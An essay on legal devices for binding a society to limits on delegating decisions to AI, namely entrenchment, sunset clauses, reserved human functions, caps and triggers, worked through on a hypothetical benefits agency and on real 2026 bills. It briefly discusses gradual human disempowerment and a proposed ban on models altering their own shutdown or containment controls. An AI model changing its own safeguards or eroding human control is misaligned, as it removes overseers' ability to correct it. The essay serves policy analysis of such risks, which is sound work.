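# Binding a society in advance to limits on AI delegation: entrenchment, sunset clauses and reauthorization

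## What it means for a society to bind itself on AI delegation

Delegation to AI means giving an AI system the power to make or carry out decisions that people used to make. A tax office delegates when software starts choosing which returns to audit, and a hospital does so when software starts setting the order of the waiting list. A society binds itself on delegation when it adopts a rule in advance that makes further delegation harder, or that ends it unless a vote renews it. Lawmakers have long used such rules for other purposes. Some constitutional clauses can be changed only by a supermajority, and some emergency powers lapse on a set date. Companies make similar but looser promises about their own AI models.

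The case for binding rests on the piecemeal way delegation usually happens. One office automates a task for reasons that are adequate at the time, another office follows, and nobody ever votes on the *end state*, the overall arrangement that these delegations add up to. People can dislike the end state even if they approved every step that led to it.

### Ulysses and the mast

The standard example of self-binding comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) has to sail past the Sirens, creatures whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, and he wants to hear the song and survive. On the advice of the sorceress Circe, he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to hold their course whatever he does. When he hears the song, he struggles to get free, but the crew can't hear it and keep rowing.

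The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) compares this with the case of a worker who always plans to save for retirement but always spends the money. She signs up for a scheme that pays part of her wage into a fund, charges her a penalty for withdrawals and requires a month's notice before she quits. Both are cases of *precommitment*, a choice made now to remove, delay or penalize a choice one expects to face later. The ropes remove the later choice, while the retirement scheme delays and penalizes it. Laws mostly work like the retirement scheme. A determined legislature can nearly always undo what an earlier one did, so the practical question about a legal limit is how long it would take to undo and how difficult that would be.

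The Ulysses story fits a society badly in a few ways. His crew could not hear the song, whereas the legislators, judges and officials who enforce a limit on AI feel the same attractions as everyone else. Ulysses also tied up only himself, while a law binds people who had no part in making it, including some not yet born. And his temptation ended once the ship passed the island, which may not happen with AI. *Humanity needs a Ulysses Pact for AI*, a short post, imagines a sequel in which the crew unties Ulysses and he orders the ship back, or hires a new and ignorant crew when the old one refuses. A fixed-term limit has the same weakness if the temptation is as strong at the end of the term as at the start.

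### A benefits agency considers automation

A hypothetical welfare agency employs 400 caseworkers who each decide 500 claims a year, 200,000 in total. The agency is considering automating these decisions. It could do so all at once, but a cautious manager would do it in stages, starting with software that sorts the files, then software that drafts the letters, then automatic approval in simple cases, and later automatic refusals. Automating each tenth of the caseload shifts 20,000 cases a year, the work of 40 caseworkers, to software. No stage requires anyone to ask the legislature whether the country wants a benefits agency in which no person decides a claim.

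It also isn't always obvious when delegation has happened. Suppose the caseworkers keep their jobs and sign every decision, but the software picks the documents they see and writes the drafts they sign. Their formal authority hasn't changed. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) distinguishes the right to decide from the capacity to process the information behind a decision, and argues that the capacity can gradually shift to an intermediary while the right stays where it was. Approving a polished draft takes less work than reconstructing the record behind it, so a busy official comes to depend on the draft. Niu's model is imperial China, where Tang dynasty emperors began sending military orders through palace eunuchs so that the orders would travel faster. The eunuchs went from carrying messages to deciding which reports reached the throne first, and eventually became more powerful than the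 chancellor.

Niu also finds, in a cross-national panel for 2016 to 2024, that states with more administrative capacity and more digital administration had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. This is weak evidence for the thesis, since a well-run state might have fewer failures to record. The historical mechanism is more persuasive, and it gives drafters reason to worry about any limit that a signature alone can satisfy.

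### How approved steps reach an end state nobody approved

Suppose three voters decide by majority on three steps of automation. Each step is worth +1 to two of them and −3 to the third, and a different voter loses each time.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| Voter B | +1 | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| Voter C | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Result | passes 2–1 | passes 2–1 | passes 2–1 | as a package, loses 3–0 |

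Every step passes, yet everyone ends up worse off than at the start. In the benefits agency, the voters might be pensioners, parents and disabled claimants. Each stage of automation might speed up payments for two of these groups and mishandle the other group's claims.

In *Simple Majority Voting*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock point out that majority rule gives a passionate opponent and a lukewarm supporter the same weight, and that both could gain if they were free to trade. Here, voter C, who would lose 3 at the first step, could pay voter A 1.5 to vote no, and both would be better off. Adding up the gains and losses would also have revealed the problem, because each step sums to −1 on its own.

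Requiring a supermajority for each step does not help much, so it is no substitute for a vote on the whole package. If ten people vote on ten steps, and each step takes 10 points from a different person and gives the other nine 1 point each, every step passes 9–1 but everyone still ends up 1 point down. The same can happen with any number of voters if the losses are large enough, and only requiring unanimity prevents it.

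The gap can arise even when no one cares more than anyone else. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, give an example with five voters and three equally important issues. Two voters favour all three proposals, and each of the other three favours a different one and opposes the rest. Each proposal passes 3–2, but three of the five voters disagree with most of the resulting package, which would lose 3–2 to its exact opposite. This result is known as Anscombe's paradox. Baharav and colleagues also extend a known safeguard, the rule of three-fourths, to voters who weight the issues differently. Under this rule, the paradox cannot occur if the winning side holds on average at least three-quarters of the total weight. In the three-voter example, each person puts three-fifths of their concern on the one step they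 lose, so the winning side has two-thirds of the votes but only two-fifths of the weight, far below three-quarters.

These voting results assume that the issues are independent, but steps of automation often are not. Some harms appear only when the steps are combined, as in the philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A man wears an electric device with settings from 0 to 1000. Once a week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each time he prefers to take the money. At the top he is in excruciating pain and would give up the fortune to be back at zero.

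The agency might face the same problem, with lost skill in place of pain. Losing 40 of 400 caseworkers changes little, and so does losing the next 40, yet when the last ones go nobody is left who knows how to decide a claim. Weighing the benefits and drawbacks of each step would have rescued the three voters, but here every step can look worthwhile. Knowing the end state isn't enough either, because Quinn lets the self-torturer try out all the settings every week, and the next one up still looks like a good trade. He lacks a stopping point, and philosophers disagree about how he should get one. Michael Bratman thinks a rational person settles on a plan and sticks to it, while Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman think it is enough to stop somewhere in good time, with or without a plan. On either view the exact place is somewhat arbitrary. The same is true of a legal limit, so somebody will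 always be able to argue, correctly, that one step past it would do no noticeable harm.

Preferences and options can also change over time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, treats deference to a model as harmful only when it leaves people with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that are not authentically theirs. Officials who have worked beside a system for ten years may come to judge its decisions by standards they picked up from it, in which case a vote taken then would measure something different from a vote taken at the start. Options can narrow even if preferences stay the same. Once the agency is down to 40 caseworkers, they can decide only 20,000 cases a year, so a legislature that switched the system off would leave 180,000 claims undecided.

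None of this would happen to a single person with consistent, unchanging preferences who could see where each step led. If she prefers the first step to the starting point, and the second step to the first, then consistency (transitivity) means that she prefers the second step to the starting point. The same reasoning applies to each later step, so she prefers the end state to the start. The self-torturer gets into trouble because his preferences are circular. He prefers each setting to the one below it, but prefers zero to the highest setting. The argument also needs her to be able to rank all the outcomes. Someone who cannot rank two goods may pursue one, switch to the other, and end up worse off than if she had pursued neither. A society meets none of these conditions reliably. Its majorities shift from one question to the next, its members change, and it often learns what harm a step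 has done only after taking it.

### Gradual disempowerment and the replies to it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a long run of such steps could lead people to lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any AI system seizing power and without any coordinated plan. In its account, these systems serve people now partly because of explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, and partly for the implicit reason that firms need workers and states need people who work and pay taxes. In a later post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit treats this usefulness as the main reason and expects institutions to drift away from human interests once human thinking stops being useful to them.

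Competition drives the process, because those who keep people in the loop lose ground to those who don't. Losses in one domain then lead to losses in others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the proceeds on shaping policy and opinion, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become effectively irreversible, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

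The benefits agency is a small example of implicit control. A minister who wants to refuse a whole class of valid claims needs 400 people to carry out the instruction, and some of them will object or talk to a journalist. Software will carry it out unless somebody built it to do otherwise.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply, accepts parts of this argument but rejects its conclusion. On its account, wages may vanish, but people will still own the capital, so the income from AI will flow to them, or governments can tax it and hand it out. Unless the AI systems are misaligned (pursuing aims their users do not share), the likely result is then an extreme concentration of power among a few humans. The notes put the disempowerment of all humans, with technical alignment solved, at roughly a tenth as likely as either that concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned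 AI. For someone designing a limit, this changes who ends up with the power more than whether there is a problem, because a claimant would still have lost all influence, in this case to a few hundred owners.

Two other points in the notes are stronger objections to binding. The first is that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good and refusing could be a grave mistake, which counts against any limit that is hard to remove. The second is that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond as it emerges, which suggests waiting. But waiting works only if people will still be willing and able to respond later. In an attempt to state the threat in its strongest form, the same notes describe a public that has stopped caring about what happens in twenty years and prefers AI systems that play down the danger. If that is even moderately likely, a plan to deal with the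 problem later is weak.

*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, asks "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" It finds no real argument that AI systems would collude against people, and expects checks and balances to last. The objection about collusion mostly misses, because people could lose control without any collusion if many separate actors faced similar pressure. The expectation of checks and balances is fairer, since widespread ownership of AI could keep any one party from dominating. But when many parties decide separately, nobody decides on the combined effect of their choices.

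In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the sociological objection that scenarios of this type contain only feedback that makes things worse. People organize, fight back and change their minds about a technology, and a forecast without such opposition describes a society that never reflects on its own condition. This objection seems right, and it makes a smooth slide less likely than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. A law limiting delegation would be an example of the opposing feedback Jedlička finds missing, but the objection gives no particular reason to be confident that the law would hold once the pressure rose.

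### Time inconsistency and the two defaults

A plan is time-inconsistent when it is best today but the same planner will no longer choose it tomorrow, despite having learned nothing new. The textbook example is someone saving for retirement, who prefers the larger, later reward when both rewards are far off but switches to the smaller, earlier one when it is near.

This could happen to the benefits agency. Suppose a government counts this year's effects in full and those of every later year at half their value. Automating refusals in year 5 would save 6 that year and do harm worth 10 in year 6. Viewed from year 1, the saving counts as 3 and the harm as 5, so the government resolves not to automate. In year 5 the saving counts as 6 and the harm still as 5, so it goes ahead. In year 6 the harm counts as the full 10. The reversal comes from giving the present special weight, not from impatience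 alone. A government that halved the value of effects again for each further year would also be short-sighted, but it would favour automating in year 5 whether it judged the plan in year 1 or in year 5. An election can also cause a reversal, by replacing the people who made the plan.

A change of mind can also be sensible. If by year 5 the software makes half as many mistakes as the caseworkers, the government has a good reason to drop its plan, but a limit that keeps it from giving in to temptation also keeps it from acting on that reason. So anyone who writes a limit has to decide what should happen if nobody acts, which is called the *default*.

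*Entrenchment* makes a rule harder to change than an ordinary law, for example by requiring a supermajority or a referendum. If nobody acts, the rule stays in force. A *sunset clause* ends a law or an authorization on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. *Mandatory reauthorization* adds a duty to review the power and vote on it again before it can continue. Entrenchment guards against hasty changes but can preserve a rule that no longer makes sense. A sunset clause can end a good rule simply because lawmakers run out of time to renew it.

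Lawmakers can attach a sunset clause to the permission to automate or to the limit on automation, and the two choices have opposite effects.

| Device | If nobody acts | Who has to win a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenched limit on automation | Caseworkers go on deciding | People who want to automate, by more than a simple majority |
| Sunset on the permission to automate | The system loses its authority and caseworkers have to decide again | People who want automation to continue, at every renewal |
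| Sunset on the limit | The agency may automate | People who want to keep the limit |

An entrenched limit and a sunset on the permission to automate both put the burden on the supporters of automation, but doing nothing has different consequences. If the limit came first, 400 caseworkers carry on as before, whereas if the agency has already automated when its permission runs out, somebody has to find people to decide 200,000 cases.

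A temporary ban on automated refusals is a sunset on the limit. It delays automation, but its expiry favours those who wanted to automate all along. Drafters can also create this kind of sunset by accident. Suppose a statute allows an agency to automate on condition that a human reviews every refusal, and the whole statute expires after five years. If the agency had no power to automate without the statute, expiry returns the work to caseworkers. If it could already automate under its general powers, expiry removes only the review requirement, and the agency can continue to automate refusals.

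## Choosing what to limit and how to word it

Once drafters have decided what should happen if nobody acts, they have to decide what the limit covers. They can reserve certain decisions for people, cap the share of decisions that software makes, require that any delegation stay reversible, or bar a step until some condition is met. Whether any of these limits works depends heavily on its wording, because an official under pressure to automate will look for the easiest way to satisfy the text. We can test drafts on the benefits agency, which has 400 caseworkers and 200,000 claims a year. Suppose it refuses 20,000 of those claims.

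### Reserving decisions for people

A *reserved function* is a decision that the law requires a human to make. A benefits agency's rule, for example, might be "Only a caseworker may refuse a claim." This protects claimants where a mistake hurts them most, and it preserves the chance that a caseworker will object to an unlawful instruction. The rule doesn't limit delegation elsewhere, so the agency could still automate every approval and fraud check.

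An official could also get round a limit on automated refusals by having the software ask for one more document and close the claim as incomplete if nothing arrives within 14 days. The claimant would get no money, even though nobody had refused the claim.

Few functions are easier to name than launching a nuclear weapon. The US Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal year 2027 defense authorization bill, the annual bill that sets military policy, would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). This ban covers only the last step. The committee left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. A president who picks from a list of targets drawn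 up by software has still made the launch decision, much as a caseworker who signs a draft has decided the claim.

The draft is looser on lethal force in general. It would ban applying such force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The standard comes from Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, and has never had a clear definition. A commander who approved a thousand targets in a morning could claim to have met it. The committee responded by adding requirements that an inspector can check. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and there must be records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. These requirements help, but they set no minimum for how much judgment the human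 must exercise.

None of this was law by mid-October 2026. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war with Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In October, the Senate's bill was still the committee text (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Until Congress acts, the human-judgment standard rests on the department's own directive, which the department can change.

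California enacted a reserved function in the No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which applies from 1 July 2027. Under the final text (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a human corroborate the decision and must notify the worker in writing. An employer that relies on the system to any lesser degree has neither duty. The act does not define "solely" or "primarily", although an employer's obligations depend on them.

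Under the No Robo Bosses Act, a human reviewer may corroborate a decision using the same data that produced the system's output. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) objects that this checks the machine against its own numbers. Suppose a warehouse system recommends firing a packer for working too slowly. The reviewer opens the log, finds the same low rate and signs. If the packer's scanner was faulty all week, the log won't show it. The act mentions better evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews, but the employer can choose not to look at it.

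Earlier drafts were stricter. According to a bill analysis for the California Legislature, one required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" whenever an employer used the system even to assist in a decision. By the time of another analysis, the duty applied only to employers that relied primarily on the system, and the final law requires no investigation. The successive summaries on CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that lawmakers also weakened enforcement by dropping workers' own right to sue for damages and giving the Labor Commissioner the power, rather than the duty, to enforce the act. They kept one strong provision, which requires an employer shown to have used a system to prove that it either did not rely primarily on the output or followed the rules. This matters a lot because workers can rarely see how a system contributed to a decision.

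California also reserved other work for people in 2026. Licensed health workers must remain the decision makers in clinical settings, and public school employees and contractors must be human (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*). The school rule reserves a job rather than a decision, so a human teacher could still hand out grades that software produced.

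Reserving a function for people has a drawback where software would do it better. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) cites research suggesting that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions. If 10% of the caseworkers' 20,000 refusals were wrong and software could halve that, the rule would leave 1,000 more people a year with a wrong decision. The rule might still be worth having, but its supporters would need a reason other than accuracy.

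### Whether human reviewers correct the machine

The obvious way to get around the agency's rule is to have software propose every refusal and one caseworker approve them all. *ProPublica*'s investigation *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) found something similar at the American health insurer Cigna, where doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months using a system that flagged them automatically. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the reporting. At that speed, one caseworker could sign all 20,000 of the agency's refusals in under seven hours.

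Reviewers with more time may still change few decisions. Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get, and staff were free to change the result. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that staff changed it in fewer than one case in a hundred.

A low correction rate doesn't prove that review is a formality, since an accurate system needs few corrections. The rate has to be compared with the system's error rate. Suppose 5% of the agency's 20,000 proposed refusals, or 1,000, were wrong. If reviewers overturned 1% of the proposals, they would change 200, and 800 wrong refusals would stand even if every correction was right.

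The best evidence that review can work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores the risk to children named in calls to a child-welfare hotline. A technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, found that the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation was 9% with workers involved and 20% for the algorithm alone.

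The Allegheny staff knew what the caller had alleged and could weigh it against the score. The Cigna doctors, according to *ProPublica*, signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. A few cases aren't enough to show what makes review effective, but it seems sensible to require that reviewers have independent information and time to use it. A better rule for the agency would be: "Only a caseworker may refuse a claim, after reading the file and recording a decision before seeing the software's recommendation." An auditor could test compliance by adding valid claims with false recommendations to refuse and counting how many the caseworkers catch.

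Careful review of individual cases can come too late. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) argues that the important judgments are often fixed earlier, in a system's objectives, data and weights, and that officials then approve outputs without seeing those judgments. Suppose the agency's software treats two changes of address in a year as a sign of fraud. A caseworker confirms that the claimant did move twice, so the refusal is correct by the agency's own criteria, but the criterion itself is questionable. Santoro illustrates the argument with a hypothetical city and offers no measurements, but the point is persuasive. It suggests reserving for humans the approval of criteria as well as the individual refusal.

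### Capping the automated share

A cap limits the total: "Software may decide no more than 40% of the agency's claims in any year." That allows 80,000 automated decisions. If the agency automates in stages of 20,000, it can complete four stages but must return to the legislature for a fifth. Of the four kinds of limit, a cap most directly addresses the piecemeal problem, because legislators have to vote on a total.

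A cap does not control which decisions the software makes. The agency could use its allowance on all 20,000 refusals and the 60,000 hardest approvals, leaving people to confirm the easy approvals. A cap therefore works better alongside a reserved function than alone.

A limit on the automated share is also easy to manipulate. Suppose the agency has automated 100,000 claims, half the total, and is over the limit. It also handles 100,000 changes of address a year by hand. If it starts counting each of these as a claim decided by a person, the automated share falls to 100,000 out of 300,000, or 33%, and the agency complies without changing anything it does. An agency whose software decides everything can even report an automated share of zero if any decision signed by a person counts as human.

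Drafters could choose a requirement that is harder to fake, such as a rule that the agency must employ at least 240 caseworkers who decide claims. If each decided 500, people would still decide 120,000 claims, and an auditor could check the number of caseworkers against the payroll. The agency might then pay people to do very little, which would waste money but keep them available. Any figure will be hard to defend against a slightly higher one, for the same reason that the self-torturer could always justify one more setting.

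### Keeping delegation reversible

A reversibility rule lets the agency automate as many tasks as it likes, provided it can undo the change: "The agency may automate a task only if it can return the task to caseworkers within 90 days." This suits a legislature that doesn't yet know whether it will like the result. It also partly answers the objection that refusing help from well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since the agency can accept the help and still give it up later.

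The rule does not prevent harm before the delegation is reversed. A claimant evicted after the software wrongly refuses a claim does not get the home back when caseworkers return. The rule also does not help if officials can still reverse the delegation but have come to see the software's standards as their own and no longer want to.

A rule that requires only a plan for returning work to people is easy to satisfy on paper. An official could file a plan that names 360 former caseworkers who would come back within 90 days, even though none of them has agreed to, and nobody would find out that the plan was worthless until the agency needed it. A stricter draft would require a demonstration: "The agency may continue to automate a task only if, in the past year, a randomly chosen office has done that task for a month without the software." Keeping enough skilled staff to pass this test is a separate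 and harder problem.

The Senate committee's weapons text partly includes this limit by requiring fail-safe manual control and ways to terminate a system. When a weapon has chosen the wrong target, people mainly want it to stop, but stopping the benefits software leaves 200,000 people waiting for a decision. Drafters who borrow the military wording for a public service would require an off switch and manual controls, but not staff who know how to use them.

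### Barring a step until a condition is met

A trigger forbids a step until a stated condition is met: "The agency may not automate refusals until an independent audit finds that the software makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers." Good evidence can end the restriction without a repeal, whereas a flat ban stays until someone repeals it. But a trigger applies only to the step it names, and whether it lifts depends on how the condition is measured.

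Suppose the software gets 2% of simple claims wrong and 10% of complicated ones, and the agency receives equal numbers of each. Its overall error rate is 6%, compared with 5% for caseworkers, so it should fail. If the agency sends the auditor only simple claims, the software's measured error rate is 2% and it passes. An honest, independent auditor can still reach the wrong answer because the agency chose the sample.

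Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban AI models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). Companies could do such work only after federal guardrails were in place and an agency had approved it. A new federal agency would write safety rules, license the training and deployment of models, and receive reports from independent auditors placed inside the leading AI companies. Employees who disabled safeguards would face criminal penalties. As of late September 2026, Khanna had shared a summary of the bill and planned to introduce it.

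If Congress passed the ban but never got the agency running, the ban would continue. Companies that wanted self-improving models would therefore have a reason to support creating the agency, and an equally strong reason to lobby for weak rules. Requiring guardrails to exist offers little protection by itself, because poor guardrails would meet the requirement. Most of the protection would come from the agency's approval, so it would depend on who ran the agency.

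A company might also have an engineer accept every change a model proposes to its own safeguards, then argue that the model changed nothing on its own. This is another instance of the signature problem. Whether the argument succeeded would depend on the bill's definitions.

Another weakness of triggers is that they normally work only once. If the agency's software passes its audit and then gets worse after an update, nothing in the draft rule restores the ban. Santoro proposes automatic pauses when a system's results move outside an expected range. The agency's rule could similarly permit automated refusals only while a yearly audit, on a random sample drawn by the auditor, keeps finding fewer mistakes.

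### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures have long handed decisions to bodies that know more than they do and may have different goals. Caputo examines how American law controls such government agencies and asks which of its doctrines could govern delegation to AI. The paper is mainly about using AI to regulate AI, and Caputo calls the analysis preliminary, but several of the doctrines carry over to the benefits agency.

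Under the US Constitution, Congress can delegate power to an agency only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. By analogy, Caputo suggests that people might have to decide certain matters themselves, such as critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI, or closely direct any AI that decides them. For risk thresholds, Caputo would let AI do the research and propose a figure, which an accountable human would then accept or reject. This arrangement is vulnerable to the problem Niu describes, in which a busy official comes to depend on whoever prepares the draft.

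Courts expect Congress to give an agency explicit authority over "major questions", meaning those of great significance. A similar rule for AI would stop the benefits agency from treating a general power to process claims as permission to automate refusals. It would also help when the statute described earlier expires, because the agency could not fall back on a general power. But an agency that automates 20,000 cases at a time could say that no single stage is major. The rule should therefore count the running total, for instance by requiring explicit authority once software decides more than 40,000 claims a year.

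The duty to give reasons lets judges supervise experts whose work they could not do. A court may be unable to say whether an agency reached the best answer, but it can check whether the agency considered the whole record and explained itself. The reasons must be the true ones, so a justification made up afterwards doesn't count. This standard is hard for AI to meet, because a language model can write a plausible refusal letter for a decision that had other causes. Caputo hopes that interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, and monitoring of a model's written reasoning could eventually give courts a better guarantee of true reasons than they get from human officials. In the meantime, a statute could require the agency to keep the inputs and the exact version of the software behind each decision. An auditor could then change the fact that the letter relies on, rerun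 the case and see whether the result changes.

In 2024 the Supreme Court also ended the practice of courts deferring to an agency's reading of the statute that authorizes it. Limits on AI delegation call for the same caution. Most of the evasions above work by redefining a word such as "refuse", "decide" or "claim", so the agency that wants to automate should not have the final say on what those words mean.

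### A drafting checklist

Penalties need as much thought as definitions. SB 947 sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Suppose a careful review costs an employer $160 and inspectors catch one violation in ten. Skipping the review then saves $160 and costs $50 on average, so the penalty would have to exceed $1,600 to deter an employer who cared only about money. Employers would find it harder to treat a remedy that undoes the decision as a routine expense.

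The table lists what a limit must specify, with example entries for a benefits agency that combines a reserved function with a cap.

| Item | What to settle | Entry for the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The act the limit covers, including other acts with the same effect | Refusing a claim, suspending it or closing it as incomplete; approving the criteria the software uses |
| Measure | How to tell whether a person or software made the decision | A decision counts as human only if a caseworker read the file and recorded a conclusion before seeing the software's recommendation |
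| Threshold | The number that triggers the limit and, for a share, the total behind it | No automated refusals, and no more than 80,000 automated decisions a year, excluding changes of address and other routine updates |
| Who measures | A body that gains nothing from automation and draws its own samples | The national auditor, who tests caseworkers each year with 200 valid claims carrying false recommendations to refuse |
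| What follows a breach | A consequence that takes effect without a new political decision | The refusal is void, the agency pays the claim until a caseworker decides it properly, and the software loses its authority until the auditor certifies a repair |

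## Entrenchment: making a limit hard to repeal

If the benefits agency's limit is in an ordinary statute, the next legislature can repeal it by a majority of one, however well it is drafted. Entrenchment makes repeal harder. It suits lawmakers who are fairly sure the limit is right but doubt their successors will resist the pressure to drop it.

### The instruments, roughly in order of strength

A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority, most often two-thirds of the votes. In a 100-seat chamber where everyone votes, it takes 50 members to block an ordinary repeal but only 34 to block one that needs two-thirds. The defenders of the caseworkers' rule can therefore drop from 50 seats to 34 and still keep it. This protection fails when most parties come under pressure at once, as in 2025, when German lawmakers found two-thirds majorities to loosen the debt brake, their constitution's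 limit on government borrowing.

Another rule requires two successive legislatures to pass the same change, with an election in between. Sweden has long amended its constitution this way, by simple majorities before and after a general election. Voters can remove the people who supported the change before the second vote, and a panic has time to pass. But a party that holds 51% of the seats for two terms can pass a change that a two-thirds rule would have blocked. The pressure to automate will probably outlast one election, so the wait may help less against it than against a sudden scare.

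A referendum gives the final decision to voters instead of legislators. In Minnesota, a simple majority of the legislature can propose a constitutional amendment, but according to Ballotpedia's *2026 Minnesota legislative session* it passes only if more than half of everyone voting in the election supports it. Skipping the question therefore has the same effect as voting no, and if 10% of voters skip it, about 56% of the rest must vote yes. Repealing an amendment takes another amendment, so the same rule protects a limit once it is in the constitution. That protection is weakest during the campaign, because companies that would profit from repeal can usually outspend the people who want to keep the limit.

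The strongest instrument is a clause that no majority may amend. Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, rules out any amendment that would affect the division into federal states or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. Even this protection can end, since under Article 146 the Basic Law lapses once the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Such clauses tend to be general, so their effect depends heavily on how judges interpret them. A German court might decide that a fully automated refusal of basic support violates human dignity, but the text doesn't settle the matter.

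### Protecting the amending rule

Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, imagine a statute that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds vote to repeal the ban. A simple majority can first repeal the two-thirds requirement, which nothing protects, and then repeal the ban. Adding another provision to protect the requirement doesn't help, because that provision is unprotected too. The solution is a requirement that also covers its own repeal. The agency's version could be: "Only a caseworker may refuse a claim. Amending or repealing this section, including this sentence, requires two-thirds of each house."

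Real constitutions often leave this gap open. Article V of the US Constitution bars amendments that deprive a state of its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, but it does not expressly bar amendments to that rule. *America's Amoral Constitution* argues that no rule in the document is unamendable. If so, one amendment could delete the guarantee and another could then reapportion the Senate. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law does not expressly protect itself either, although German constitutional lawyers generally treat it as protected.

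Applying an entrenchment rule to its own repeal closes the logical gap, but somebody still has to enforce the rule. Under the US Senate's standing rules, two-thirds of the senators voting must agree to end debate on a change to those rules. In 2013 a majority avoided this requirement by voting 52 to 48 that the existing rule already allowed a simple majority to end debate on most nominations, and no outside body stopped them.

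A legislature can also defeat the purpose of a protected text without changing it. Posner and Vermeule suggest several ways to do this in the park example, such as giving newer bicycles another name, fining police officers who ticket cyclists, or reopening the park as a "recreational area". These tricks don't worry them much, because courts already look for disguised conflicts between laws, for example in tax cases. That is a fair answer to the renamed park, but it works less well for budgets. If the legislature kept the caseworkers' rule but funded only 40 caseworkers, a court would find it hard to treat the budget as a repeal, and claims would pile up until repealing the rule seemed to be in claimants' interest.

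### What a supermajority buys

Suppose the rule has a 30% chance of repeal in each session if repeal requires a simple majority, and a 5% chance if it requires two-thirds. Its chance of lasting ten sessions is then about 3% (0.7^10) under simple majority and about 60% (0.95^10) under two-thirds.

| Chance of repeal | In the first session | Within 5 sessions | Within 10 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
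| Simple majority, 30% every session | 30% | 83% | 97% |
| Two-thirds, 5% every session | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| Two-thirds, 5% at first and 5 points more each session | 5% | 56% | 97% |

The 97% and 40% figures assume that the chance of repeal is the same in every session and that earlier attempts don't affect it. These assumptions fail when pressure for repeal mounts. If neighbouring states automate and cut their costs, the expected savings from repeal grow every year. A failed attempt can also help the next one. When a repeal bill gets 60 of the 67 votes it needs, its backers know they have to win over seven more members.

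In the bottom row of the table, the chance of repeal per session rises steadily, reaching 50% in the tenth. The chance that repeal has happened by then is about 97%, the same as for an unentrenched rule under constant pressure. The two-thirds requirement still delays repeal, which becomes more likely than not by the fifth session, compared with the second under simple majority. But anyone who had relied on the constant 5% would not have expected that until the fourteenth.

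A lack of independence between years can also protect the rule. If 34 committed opponents of automation hold safe seats, a repeal that fails this year will probably fail next year for the same reason, and the rule could last far longer than you would expect from the table. So a designer needs to estimate both the odds of repeal in the coming session and which way opinion and costs are moving.

### Whether an ordinary legislature may bind its successors

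This arithmetic matters only if the two-thirds requirement is binding. Such a requirement is normally binding in a constitution but normally not in an ordinary American statute, because the courts' traditional view is that a legislature cannot bind its successors. If two statutes conflict and no reading can reconcile them, the later one prevails. After an Ohio statute "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat, the US Supreme Court held that the legislature could not entrench that choice.

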